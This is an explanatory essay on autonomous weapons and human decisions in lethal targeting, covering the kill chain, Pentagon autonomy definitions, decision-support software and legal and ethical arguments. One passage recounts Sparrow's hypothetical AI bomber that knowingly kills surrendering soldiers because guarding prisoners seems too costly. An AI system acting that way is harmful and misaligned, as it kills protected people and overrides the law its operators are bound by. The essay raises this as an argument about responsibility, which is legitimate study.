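# Human judgement in decisions to use lethal force, and official assurances that a person stays in the loop

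## How a decision to use lethal force is made, and where a person can take part

Governments that field weapons with autonomous functions usually promise that people will keep judgement, control or responsibility over the use of force. The shortest version of this promise is that a human stays "in the loop", meaning the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that an armed force goes through whenever it attacks something. American military leaders have repeatedly tried to assure troops and the public that artificial intelligence (AI) will not replace people as the final decision-makers on a strike, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, a news report of June 2026. But a decision to kill has many parts, and different people or machines can take different ones. A promise that a person decides could mean that a named officer looked at the evidence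 about one target and was free to say no, or it could mean much less human involvement than that.

Militaries call the whole process targeting. It starts well before anyone fires, with a government's aims for the war, and runs down to the operator at the front, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence research body. The study distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which planners identify and locate a target days or even weeks ahead, from dynamic targeting, in which a target appears during operations and staff must deal with it quickly. Dynamic strikes put the most strain on human judgement because staff have to make much the same checks in far less time.

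### One strike, step by step

Suppose an army is hunting a truck-mounted rocket launcher that has been firing on its positions. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on such a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call the sequence the kill chain. (These steps come from the edition before 1 May 2026, when the Air Force released a revision that added requirements on mitigating civilian harm, as the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) records.)

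As a drone passes over a farm, software can mark something truck-shaped under the trees. This kind of automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. A person may decide nothing at the moment of detection, but commanders decided earlier what the sensors should look for and where.

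The next step is identification, called "fix". A person or a system has to confirm that the shape is a launcher and establish its position. Software can compare the image with stored examples and suggest a label. An analyst can accept the label or ask for a second look from another angle. This step is easy to underrate, but once the blurred shape under some trees has been labelled a launcher, everyone further down the chain treats it as one. Sensors then keep the vehicle in view, and if they lose it, the staff may have to identify it again.

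Armies usually have more possible targets than weapons to use on them, so someone has to choose, and software can rank the list. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* relays an unnamed official's account of generative AI doing this, in which staff enter a list of possible targets and the system prioritizes them based on factors such as where aircraft are. People then review the result and take responsibility for acting on it. The account is second-hand and anonymous, so it deserves some caution, but it illustrates how selection can work with such software. The reviewer may reorder the list or remove targets. She may also never look at the entries near the bottom, in which case nobody has really decided against attacking them.

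Approval can be the longest step. Air Force staff check the target against the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when troops may use force), the law of war and the list of places they must not strike, and they estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Tollast and colleagues write that if a family lives in the farmhouse, someone with the authority to accept the risk to them has to do so after others have quantified and reduced it. A computer can produce the estimate, but the approver decides whether to accept it.

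The rank of the person who approves a strike varies widely. Ministers reserve decisions on some very sensitive targets for themselves. An American air commander can delegate authority over urgent targets to the head of the operations centre, or to an aircrew who must meet set criteria before releasing a weapon. Tollast and colleagues expect that in a large war, with hundreds of strikes a day, most of these decisions would fall to mid-level or even junior commanders. An assurance that a commander approved a strike can therefore refer to a general with a legal adviser present or to a captain using a tablet.

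Then someone releases the weapon. Under the Air Force's procedure, the engage step includes one more confirmation that the target is hostile, which is a safeguard if the person confirming has fresh information. When the aircraft that found the target also carries the weapon, the Air Force says the last steps may go ahead without a lengthy approval process. Some weapons can fire automatically if soldiers have set them to.

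After launch, a person can steer the weapon or leave it to steer itself. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight even after losing the radio signal, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). An operator can turn the weapon away only while the radio link holds. If the link breaks, the approval given minutes earlier is the last human decision in the attack, even if a vehicle has since arrived at the target.

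Last, somebody checks the result of the strike. Software can compare images from before and after, while staff decide whether to strike again. This step gets little attention in arguments about autonomy, though an army would discover at this point that it had mistaken a crane lorry for a launcher.

Even in a small strike, several people share these decisions. CSIS counts three to six for a single first-person-view drone (one that the pilot flies through its own camera) hitting a target in Ukraine: a pilot for each drone in the strike, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decision. An assurance that a person stays in the loop could refer to any of them, so it is not very informative unless officials specify which one they mean.

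### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary narrows things down by asking about two of the steps only, selection and release.

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only a target that a person has selected or approved. The American term for such a weapon is a semi-autonomous weapon system, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives "fire and forget" missiles as the example. The gunner of a Javelin anti-tank missile, for instance, locks it onto a tank and fires, then takes cover while the missile steers itself to the chosen tank.

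With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon calls such a weapon an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Phalanx, the radar-directed gun on many warships, works this way in its automatic mode. It detects incoming missiles and fires at them by itself because waiting for a sailor to approve each shot would be too slow, but the crew can order it to stop firing.

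A human is out of the loop when a weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without anyone approving or supervising. Israel's Harpy drone could do this from the early 1990s. It detected enemy radar transmitters and destroyed them. People still decided whether and where to launch it, knowing it would attack radars, but they did not choose which radar it attacked.

If the operator does nothing, perhaps because of distraction or confusion, a weapon with a person "in the loop" does not attack, but one with a person "on the loop" does. A supervised weapon is still autonomous, because it selects the targets even when a person is watching. An official can therefore promise human supervision of an autonomous weapon without contradiction.

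These labels describe how soldiers use a weapon, and the hardware alone often doesn't determine which label applies. According to Just Security, the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each engagement. If so, the company built something close to an autonomous weapon, and its customers use it as a semi-autonomous one. People can also disagree about what counts as a person selecting a target, especially when the person chooses a group of vehicles and the weapon chooses one of them.

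### Software that shapes a killing without being a weapon

These terms classify weapons, but much of the AI now in military use consists of decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not itself release weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) describes tools that combine satellite images, sensor data, social media and phone signals, and turn them into analyses, predictions and recommendations. The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. The US military uses it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

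Such software can determine most of what matters in a strike even when the weapon is an ordinary guided bomb. In the farm example, a program flags the truck, labels it a launcher, puts it at the top of the list and proposes an aircraft, and an officer presses "approve". By the definitions above, the officer is in the loop, and the strike may involve no autonomous weapon. The ICRC worries that an officer who acts on the system's output alone becomes a "human rubber stamp". It points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and says this is especially pronounced under pressure. When several such systems feed one another, an early error can also pass through all of them and reach the officer looking like an established fact.

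Speed makes this worse, or at least harder to rule out. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that American forces had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours, Task & Purpose reported. That averages about one target every three minutes. The average shows how much reviewing is needed before all those targets can be called "approved", but not how long anyone spent on a given target, because many staff work in parallel and planners had prepared data on Iran for decades. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

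A person with good software and time to question it may well judge better than a person with neither. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. The ICRC itself accepts that careful use of these tools can make a commander better informed and reduce the risk to civilians. But an assurance that a person is present can be true whether or not that person questions the software.

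Rules about autonomous weapons mostly do not cover this layer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. To cover it, CSIS wants to count any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon. That definition would include a program that commands drones by itself, but not clearly one that makes a recommendation and waits for a person to click.

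### Three rules that call for a judgement

Much of what the approver should consider comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of war. The ICRC lists distinction, proportionality and precautions among the principles that bind any use of force, with or without AI. All three appear in a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

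- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, so the truck under the trees has to be a rocket launcher and not the farmer's crane lorry.
- Proportionality: attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, so destroying one launcher may not justify a bomb that would bring down a house with six people in it.
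- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide on a strike must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, which might mean waiting twenty minutes until the launcher has driven clear of the house.

A machine can help with each of these. The ICRC says that software in some states already estimates likely civilian casualties, and that commanders use the estimate as one source among others. But an estimate of six deaths doesn't settle whether six is excessive for destroying one launcher at that point in the battle. Somebody has to weigh the deaths against the military advantage, and the two have no common measure. The ICRC holds that IHL requires a human to make that judgement and remain accountable for the result. The duty to take precautions also continues after a strike is approved, because attackers must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target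 is the wrong one. A person who approves a weapon that can't be recalled is unable to do this after launch.

### What an assurance can assert

An official who says a human is in the loop may be making any of four claims, and one can be true while the others are false.

An official who says that a person stays in the loop may be describing current practice, in which people approve the strikes. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, made this kind of statement when he told Task & Purpose that the US military is not using AI to replace humans. Such a statement can be accurate without committing anyone to continue the practice.

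He may be describing a design requirement. The Pentagon's directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A design that allows judgement does not ensure that anyone exercises it in a given attack. The Congressional Research Service also states that the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon.

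He may be announcing a policy on use, an order about what soldiers must do with the weapon they have. This is probably closest to what most listeners hear. But policies have exceptions, and governments rewrite them. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that makes it possible for AI to play a larger role in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

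Or he may mean only that a person or the state will answer for whatever happens. That is worth something, but it applies only afterwards, and it can mean little if nobody has settled what the person should have done. According to a 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum, published Australian doctrine has not yet set out what standard applies to a commander who authorises a strike when AI wrote the recommendation and the loop takes under 90 seconds.

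A hypothetical weapon, the Lapwing, shows how much a person's part in the decision can vary. It is a small armed drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for vehicles matching a stored profile and sends an operator a picture of each match. In manual mode it waits for the operator's approval before attacking, while in automatic mode it attacks the best match without waiting. Four governments buy it, and each tells its parliament that the Lapwing keeps a human in the loop.

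When one government says a person stays in the loop, it means that its operators have approved every strike so far. That is true because nobody has jammed the radio link yet, and the operators have no orders for what to do when somebody does. Another means that the Lapwing drone has a screen, an approve button and an abort button. The buttons work, but its troops leave the drone in automatic mode on most nights. A third forbids automatic mode unless a brigade commander authorises it, so its operators approve each target until one does. The fourth always uses automatic mode and holds the officer who launches the drone responsible for whatever it hits. By the definition given earlier, that government's human is out of the loop, or at best on it if someone is watching the screen.

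The third government has made the strongest promise of the four, but its parliament does not know how long the operator looks at each picture, or whether another program had already identified the truck to her as a launcher.

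## When a person, and not the weapon, has selected the target

In American policy, whether a weapon like the Lapwing is autonomous depends on who selects its targets. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" chosen by an operator. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

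The glossary defines an operator as a person. This matters because the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised the 2012 directive, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. If software could be an operator, a drone that took its targets from another program would count as semi-autonomous, and the category would mean very little.

The directive bans neither kind of weapon. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials and others often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The definitions may change soon. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 wording is still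 the one to use.

### What the operator has to decide

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The operator only has to decide which targets to attack. The Congressional Research Service points out that the definitions depend mainly on this human role rather than on how sophisticated the weapon is. A drone from the early 1990s can therefore count as autonomous while a new one that makes heavy use of machine learning does not.

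The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The definition does not cover what operators must see or know, and sometimes they see very little. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft that is too far away to see, without an image of it. A computer identifies a potential target, usually from radar, and the pilot considers its altitude, speed, any friend-or-foe signal and the general situation before he decides to shoot.

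Some of the missiles a pilot might use carry no data about the particular aircraft he chose. Such a missile flies to a point in the sky, turns on its seeker and homes in on whatever matches its settings. The pilot has still selected the target, but only because he fired so that nothing else should be in view when the seeker turns on. The directive accepts these weapons as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. Even ordinary semi-autonomous weapons therefore have some chance of hitting something nobody chose, though a short flight and a narrow field of view keep that chance small.

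The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, an early homing weapon, worked in the same way. It ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found. If they had fired it into empty sea, it could have homed in on a ship that nobody had chosen.

### Selecting a group

The operator may also select several targets at once. The directive defines a specific target group as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify.

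The Pentagon added this definition in 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version of the policy, calls it the most significant clarification in the new text and writes that the undefined term had caused considerable confusion (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). For example, if "enemy tanks" were a group, a drone that hunted for tanks across a whole province would be semi-autonomous, because a person had selected "enemy tanks" before launch.

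There are practical reasons to let a person select a group of targets rather than a single one. A pilot facing several approaching aircraft may fire several missiles at them without caring which missile hits which aircraft. Some bombs and missiles release smaller munitions above a group of vehicles that a person has chosen. Each munition then selects its own vehicle without human intervention (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2021). If there are ten tanks and four munitions, the munitions determine which four tanks are hit. The weapon is still semi-autonomous by the American definition because a person chose the group of ten.

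Just Security argues that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bounded a group must be, and infers from the examples that "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad. The directive is clearer on this point than the article suggests, because it excludes general classes and so directly rules out that category. But the definition does not specify how long a group remains a group once an operator has selected it, and Just Security gives a good example of why this matters.

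### The tanks that scattered

In a scenario discussed in Just Security, a brigade's reconnaissance aircraft detects a formation of enemy tanks. The brigade launches a swarm of drones at the formation, but by the time they arrive twenty minutes later, the tanks have split up to look for cover. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the drones may then search for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation, and doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement.

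Suppose eight tanks are on a road when the operator approves the attack at noon, and at 12:20 one of the drones detects a tank behind a barn. Has a person selected that tank?

If a reconnaissance drone has kept all eight in view since noon while sending their positions to the swarm, the answer should be yes. The formation no longer exists, but it was only a way of pointing out eight vehicles, and this is one of them. It seems too literal to object that the directive allows the selection of a formation and there no longer is one. If a pilot fires two missiles at a pair of fighters and the fighters then turn in opposite directions, he has still selected both.

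If nobody kept watch on the eight tanks, the drones have only a description to go on. They can recognise a tank, and perhaps its model, but they can't distinguish the eight from any other tanks nearby. They would therefore be attacking a type of target, which does not count as a specific target group under the directive. The operator's selection lapsed before the drones arrived, when neither a person nor a sensor could tell her eight tanks from others. A workable test is whether her approval still singles out this vehicle from everything else the weapon could find and hit. The Pentagon has not published such a test, and the directive does not settle the matter.

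Delay matters mainly because it enlarges the area where the tanks could be. A tank that leaves the road at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within one kilometre after two minutes, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After twenty minutes it can be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. A tank that the drones find in the smaller area is probably one of the eight, but one found in the larger area could belong to another unit, be a wreck, or have a crew who are trying to surrender.

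A selection doesn't expire after a fixed number of minutes, though. Twenty minutes in an empty desert may matter less than two minutes in a town where fifty tanks are fighting. The eight tanks could even stay selected for an hour if the drones could recognise each one. Scharre and Horowitz thought in 2015 that more sophisticated weapons might be able to identify a specific tank by its unique signature. Better recognition software would then preserve the operator's choice.

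Even if the area stays small, drones that search for a broader category, such as "any armoured vehicle" instead of tanks, may attack troop carriers, recovery vehicles and armoured ambulances that were never part of the formation.

A commander could often justify hitting a ninth tank on the grounds that enemy tanks are lawful targets in almost any circumstances. But whoever approved the strike at noon had an estimate of civilian harm only for eight tanks on a stretch of road. Nobody has estimated the harm from striking a tank behind a barn, where a family may be sheltering.

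The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If they cannot, they must stop or obtain further input from the operator. A swarm built to this rule might break off the attack, or send back a picture of the tank behind the barn and wait. The 2023 text added the limit on area, which Scharre takes to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

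But the rule applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it does not restrict what the commander may intend. If a commander intends the drones to destroy any tank within ten kilometres during the next hour, they can stay within both limits and still select every target themselves. Such limits make an autonomous weapon more predictable, but not semi-autonomous.

### Five weapons near the line

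The easiest case to classify is a weapon that keeps homing on its target after the radio link fails. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target even after losing contact, according to Just Security, although operators still did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. A person chose the target before the link failed, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. The operator can no longer call off the attack, and this matters, but the same is true once an artillery shell has been fired. A harder case is a drone that loses its target behind smoke and then locks onto a similar vehicle on the other side. The drone has then selected a target itself, even if its manual describes this differently.

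The Harpy, the Israeli anti-radar drone, selects its own target. Brookings, a Washington think tank, contrasts it with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on air-defence radars. A crew directs HARM at its target, and the missile has only a short flight in which to find it. The Harpy circles over a wide area until a radar transmits, so it can destroy a radar that nobody knew was there.

CEPA, another Washington think tank, partly defends the Harpy on the grounds that its behaviour is predictable, since a person sets the area and the range of radio frequencies before launch and the drone can't learn or change these rules. This is a fair point about the risk, but the person has specified only a type of target within a boundary, namely any radar in that area on those frequencies, so the Harpy is autonomous by the American definition. A commander may still prefer it to a semi-autonomous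 weapon whose operator is guessing.

It is hard to establish whether a person selected the targets attacked by the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible autonomous use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters loyal to the warlord Khalifa Haftar during his failed siege of Tripoli. According to Just Security, the drones attacked without a data connection to their operators, which led some analysts to call the weapon fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

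Both sides could be right about the facts they stress. The drone could have lacked a connection during the attack whether it searched for its own targets or an operator had locked it onto a particular truck before the link went down. Neither the missing link nor the company's description of how people are meant to use the drone establishes whether anybody had selected that truck. This evidence therefore doesn't support the common claim that the Kargu-2 was the first autonomous weapon to hunt people.

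The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb could hold their course without a signal. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and onboard computer vision could identify and prioritise targets. If so, the software helped determine which aircraft the drones hit. A row of bombers on one particular part of an airfield is a discrete group, and parked aircraft do not scatter like tanks, so the group an operator selected should usually still be there after a few minutes without contact. On this evidence the attack looks semi-autonomous. An instruction to find any bomber anywhere on the base would be harder to classify, because it combines a small area with a general class of target.

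Anduril's Altius drone raises a different problem, because it can apparently do more by itself than its operators allow. Its software can coordinate a group of drones that find and attack targets together under one person's command. The evidence that operators limit the drone is a 2023 statement by Anduril's chief executive, who should know how the company's product works. But he was describing practice at that time, and a customer could have different rules today.

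### What a weapon can do and what it may do

Under the American definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, and semi-autonomous if someone intends it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on capability and the second on purpose, the Lapwing from the previous section could meet both. It can select targets in automatic mode, and an army could buy it intending never to use that mode.

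The Department of Defense deals with part of this overlap by requiring special approval for weapons that have both modes, with some exemptions. The text exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they "are intended to function" as autonomous ones, and a question in the accompanying flow chart is whether the system is "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. This wording is slightly looser than Scharre's reading, which is that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs a review. An army that had promised to leave the Lapwing in manual mode might try to argue that the weapon was exempt.

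At least three things can change a weapon's status without anyone altering its airframe or its warhead:

- A setting. The Aegis system on American warships and the Patriot air-defence system both have modes with different degrees of autonomy, and the crew can change the mode.
- An order. The automatic mode may be installed but forbidden until a senior officer permits it, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the radio link.
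- A software update. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, notes that a weapon needs a fresh review if an update adds autonomous functions, even after years in service.

American commanders must use a weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, and they need specific approval before they use or modify it in a way that would require the special review. An order can still make a Lapwing autonomous for a night, but the officer who gives it may be breaking these rules, which help only if somebody checks the setting.

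This is the best argument for classifying weapons by capability. An inspector can examine a drone's software to find out whether it has an automatic mode, but not what orders its crew will have next month. Those orders are most likely to change when a war is going badly. Exports make authorisation weaker still. Human Rights Watch warns that the United States loses exclusive control over its autonomous weapons once it sells them. The buyer gets the weapon's full capability but is not bound by the seller's internal orders.

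A definition based on capability alone, on the other hand, covers too many weapons, and would put a ship's anti-missile gun in the same class as a drone that hunts for soldiers. The Wren torpedo could have found a ship by itself, and so could many homing missiles that navies have carried for decades. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, and that a definition must consider the doctrine for using a weapon as well as its technical specifications. They also counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defensive systems with a supervised autonomous mode, mostly to stop incoming missiles and rockets.

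A weapon's capability can also change. A drone with a camera and a decent processor may need only a software update to select its own targets, so an inspector who examined it in March would not know what it could do in May. If a company gets no credit for building in an approval step that soldiers can't switch off, it has less reason to build one.

That last case suggests that the distinction should depend on whether the weapon is able to attack without an operator's consent. If the Altius is physically unable to, it is semi-autonomous on either approach. If the consent step exists only in a manual, or in a menu that the crew can reach, the Altius is an autonomous weapon that people have agreed not to use as one. Just Security attributes the restraint to both the drone's design and its operating procedures, without establishing how much each contributes. A government that calls its drone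 semi-autonomous should be able to say how much each contributes in its own case, and to name the rank of the officer who can unlock the autonomous mode.

### Where the weapon ends

All of this assumes that one can tell where the weapon ends and the rest of the army begins. CSIS argues that the software that directs a force is now part of the weapon. Its paper distinguishes the autonomy of individual drones from that of the software layer above them, which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs hundreds or thousands of drones at once. CSIS thinks no one has yet fielded a drone that does everything by itself, although Russia's V2U has come closest. It expects the upper layer eventually to make decisions across the whole kill chain.

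The current definitions might miss a version of the tank example. Suppose a program at brigade headquarters picks out eight tanks and assigns one to each of eight drones, and no person approves the assignments. Each drone attacks only the tank it was assigned. Considered alone, a drone fits neither definition. It isn't autonomous, because it did not select its target, or semi-autonomous, because no person selected it either. The headquarters program may be outside the directive altogether if the Pentagon does not treat it as a weapon system.

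CSIS's proposed definition would close this gap by counting the headquarters program itself as an autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz had already written in 2015 that a weapon system includes the launching platform, the sensors, the communications links and the targeting process. On their view, the program and its eight drones are one autonomous weapon, and the existing definition covers them if officials treat them as a single system.

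But when CSIS explains the proposal, it goes further and includes any munition or program within the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Taken literally, that would cover software that only recommends targets, and could cover a program that plans fuel deliveries to an airbase. Reviewers who had to examine all of these programs would probably examine most of them badly. CSIS is also less interested in restraining autonomy than in having the United States begin experimenting with it now, so as not to fall behind Russia.

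Drawing the boundary around the whole chain would still be an improvement, because an army could no longer call its drones semi-autonomous when a program had chosen all their targets. It would not help much if the brigade added an officer who received the eight assignments on a screen and pressed "approve" four seconds later. Under the Pentagon's definition, the operator would have selected the targets, because a person had identified all eight for engagement.

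## Why a human decision is demanded, and what would satisfy the demand

An officer who approves eight targets in four seconds has selected them by the American definition, but hardly anyone who campaigns for a human decision would accept that as enough. Their standard depends on why they want a person to decide. The usual reasons concern the law of war, responsibility for deaths, and the dignity of the people killed. These reasons lead to different requirements, and a government can meet one while falling well short of another.

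### The law addresses people

A position paper on autonomous weapons by the ICRC (2026) sets out the legal argument in detail. The argument starts from the premise that states and armed groups are abstractions, which can obey the law only through what people do. Some rules on precautions expressly name "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

The next premise is that these people have to judge particular circumstances. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps his protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he is taking part. A camera could record the same scene in both cases. A soldier putting down his rifle and raising his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it and fire. States disagree about what a white flag means, since some treat it as surrender and others as a request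 to talk. A person's status can also change within seconds, for example when he is wounded.

The last premise is that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the person or object it hits, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike. The user therefore lacks much of what they need to make the judgement the law requires. The ICRC concludes that people must make this judgement themselves and not leave it to the weapon.

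One objection is that a person can make the judgement beforehand. A commander who shells a crossroads decides before the shells land, and the shells have no means of rechecking the target. By the same reasoning, she could decide that anything matching a certain profile, in a given area and hour, will be a lawful target.

The ICRC accepts much of this. It holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can assess anything between activation and strike if the weapon works without intervention. But the commander must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the weapon's area of operation and at any time while it is active. She must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks she can do this only under strict constraints. A weapon that looks for the kind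 of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over may also hit trucks full of fleeing civilians, however carefully she plans. One that looks for the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship.

Proportionality is harder to judge in advance, because both the harm to civilians and the military advantage depend on where and when the strike happens. The ICRC allows some flexibility when several strikes serve one plan. If a commander sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences, she may weigh each strike in light of what it adds to that attack. If the strikes are not connected in this way, she has to justify each one separately, before she knows what it will hit.

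The ICRC says that instructions given in advance aren't enough by themselves, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after launch. An artillery shell lands within a minute or two, but much more can change on the ground while a weapon circles for six hours. If a commander could feasibly use a slower weapon that would let her step in and spare civilians, the law may require her to use it.

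The objection therefore defeats the claim that a person must approve each target, but not the claim that a person must have good grounds for believing that whatever the weapon hits will be a lawful target. On its own, the legal argument supports tight limits more than it supports human approval of each target. It also relies partly on the ICRC's view that machines cannot reliably interpret surrender or injury. Machines that recognised these more reliably could weaken that part of the argument, although people would still hold the legal duties.

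### Somebody has to answer for the deaths

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument about responsibility its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned. It had correctly identified that the soldiers wanted to surrender and bombed them anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the system made the decision.

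He assumes that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He regards this as the least we owe an enemy, whom we would otherwise be treating like vermin, and he thinks grieving families are entitled to know who was responsible and why their relative was killed. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, since courts cannot deter war crimes if there is never anyone to prosecute.

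Sparrow then rules out each candidate for blame. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it may do things they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander sent the weapon out but did not choose to bomb those men. The machine made that choice, but punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. Sparrow concludes that if nobody can be held responsible, it is wrong to use the weapon. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too immature to bear the guilt themselves.

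Armed forces can answer that the commander is responsible. An artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target because he accepted that risk when he gave the order, and his state can be liable too. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for what the machines do.

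Sparrow replies that the comparison with artillery holds only if "autonomous" just means "not fully predictable". If the machine really chooses its targets, punishing the officer is unjust, because he had no control over the choice. An officer who volunteered for the blank cheque would have less to complain about, but signing it would not give him control, which matters in court. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Tribunals may find it hard to convict someone who lacked these, even if politicians want a culprit. So the blank cheque could lead to compensation and a resignation, but probably not to a fair conviction for bombing men who were trying to surrender.

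*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later paper in the journal that published Sparrow's, contends that his argument rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. It is also unclear how much of his argument applies to real weapons. Sparrow's bomber has something like beliefs and desires of its own, which the Harpy lacks, and Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. An officer who launches a Harpy can be held responsible for it in the ordinary way. The argument gets stronger as weapons learn and become less predictable, so it is more a warning about where the technology may lead than a case against every weapon that selects its own targets.

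One part of the argument doesn't depend on machines being able to think, though. Sparrow says that when armies use anti-personnel mines, nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. The same would be true if a commander released drones with a vague target profile over a district. Although she would have decided that some people would die, nobody would have decided which ones.

Sparrow also thought that human approval would avoid the problem only in the short to medium term. When he contacted the manager of the US Army's robotics programme, the manager was quick to insist that a human operator would approve any decision to open fire. But Sparrow expected armies to drop this requirement as combat got faster and enemies attacked the radio links, because a weapon that needs human approval is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. He saw a difficulty even when a person makes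 the final decision. Engineers were already working on cockpit displays in which software interprets the radar data and marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If a pilot shoots down an airliner because the display marked it as hostile, it is not clear that the pilot is to blame.

### Death by machine

A weapon may seem objectionable even if it never hits the wrong person and its commander answers for every strike. Many people think that anyone who kills a person should at least recognise the target as a person, whose life is a reason not to fire. A machine matches sensor readings to a profile without recognising this. If both claims are true, letting a machine select people to kill wrongs them, even when a soldier could lawfully have shot the same people. An ICRC expert said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous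 weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC have called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross", in an appeal quoted in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*.

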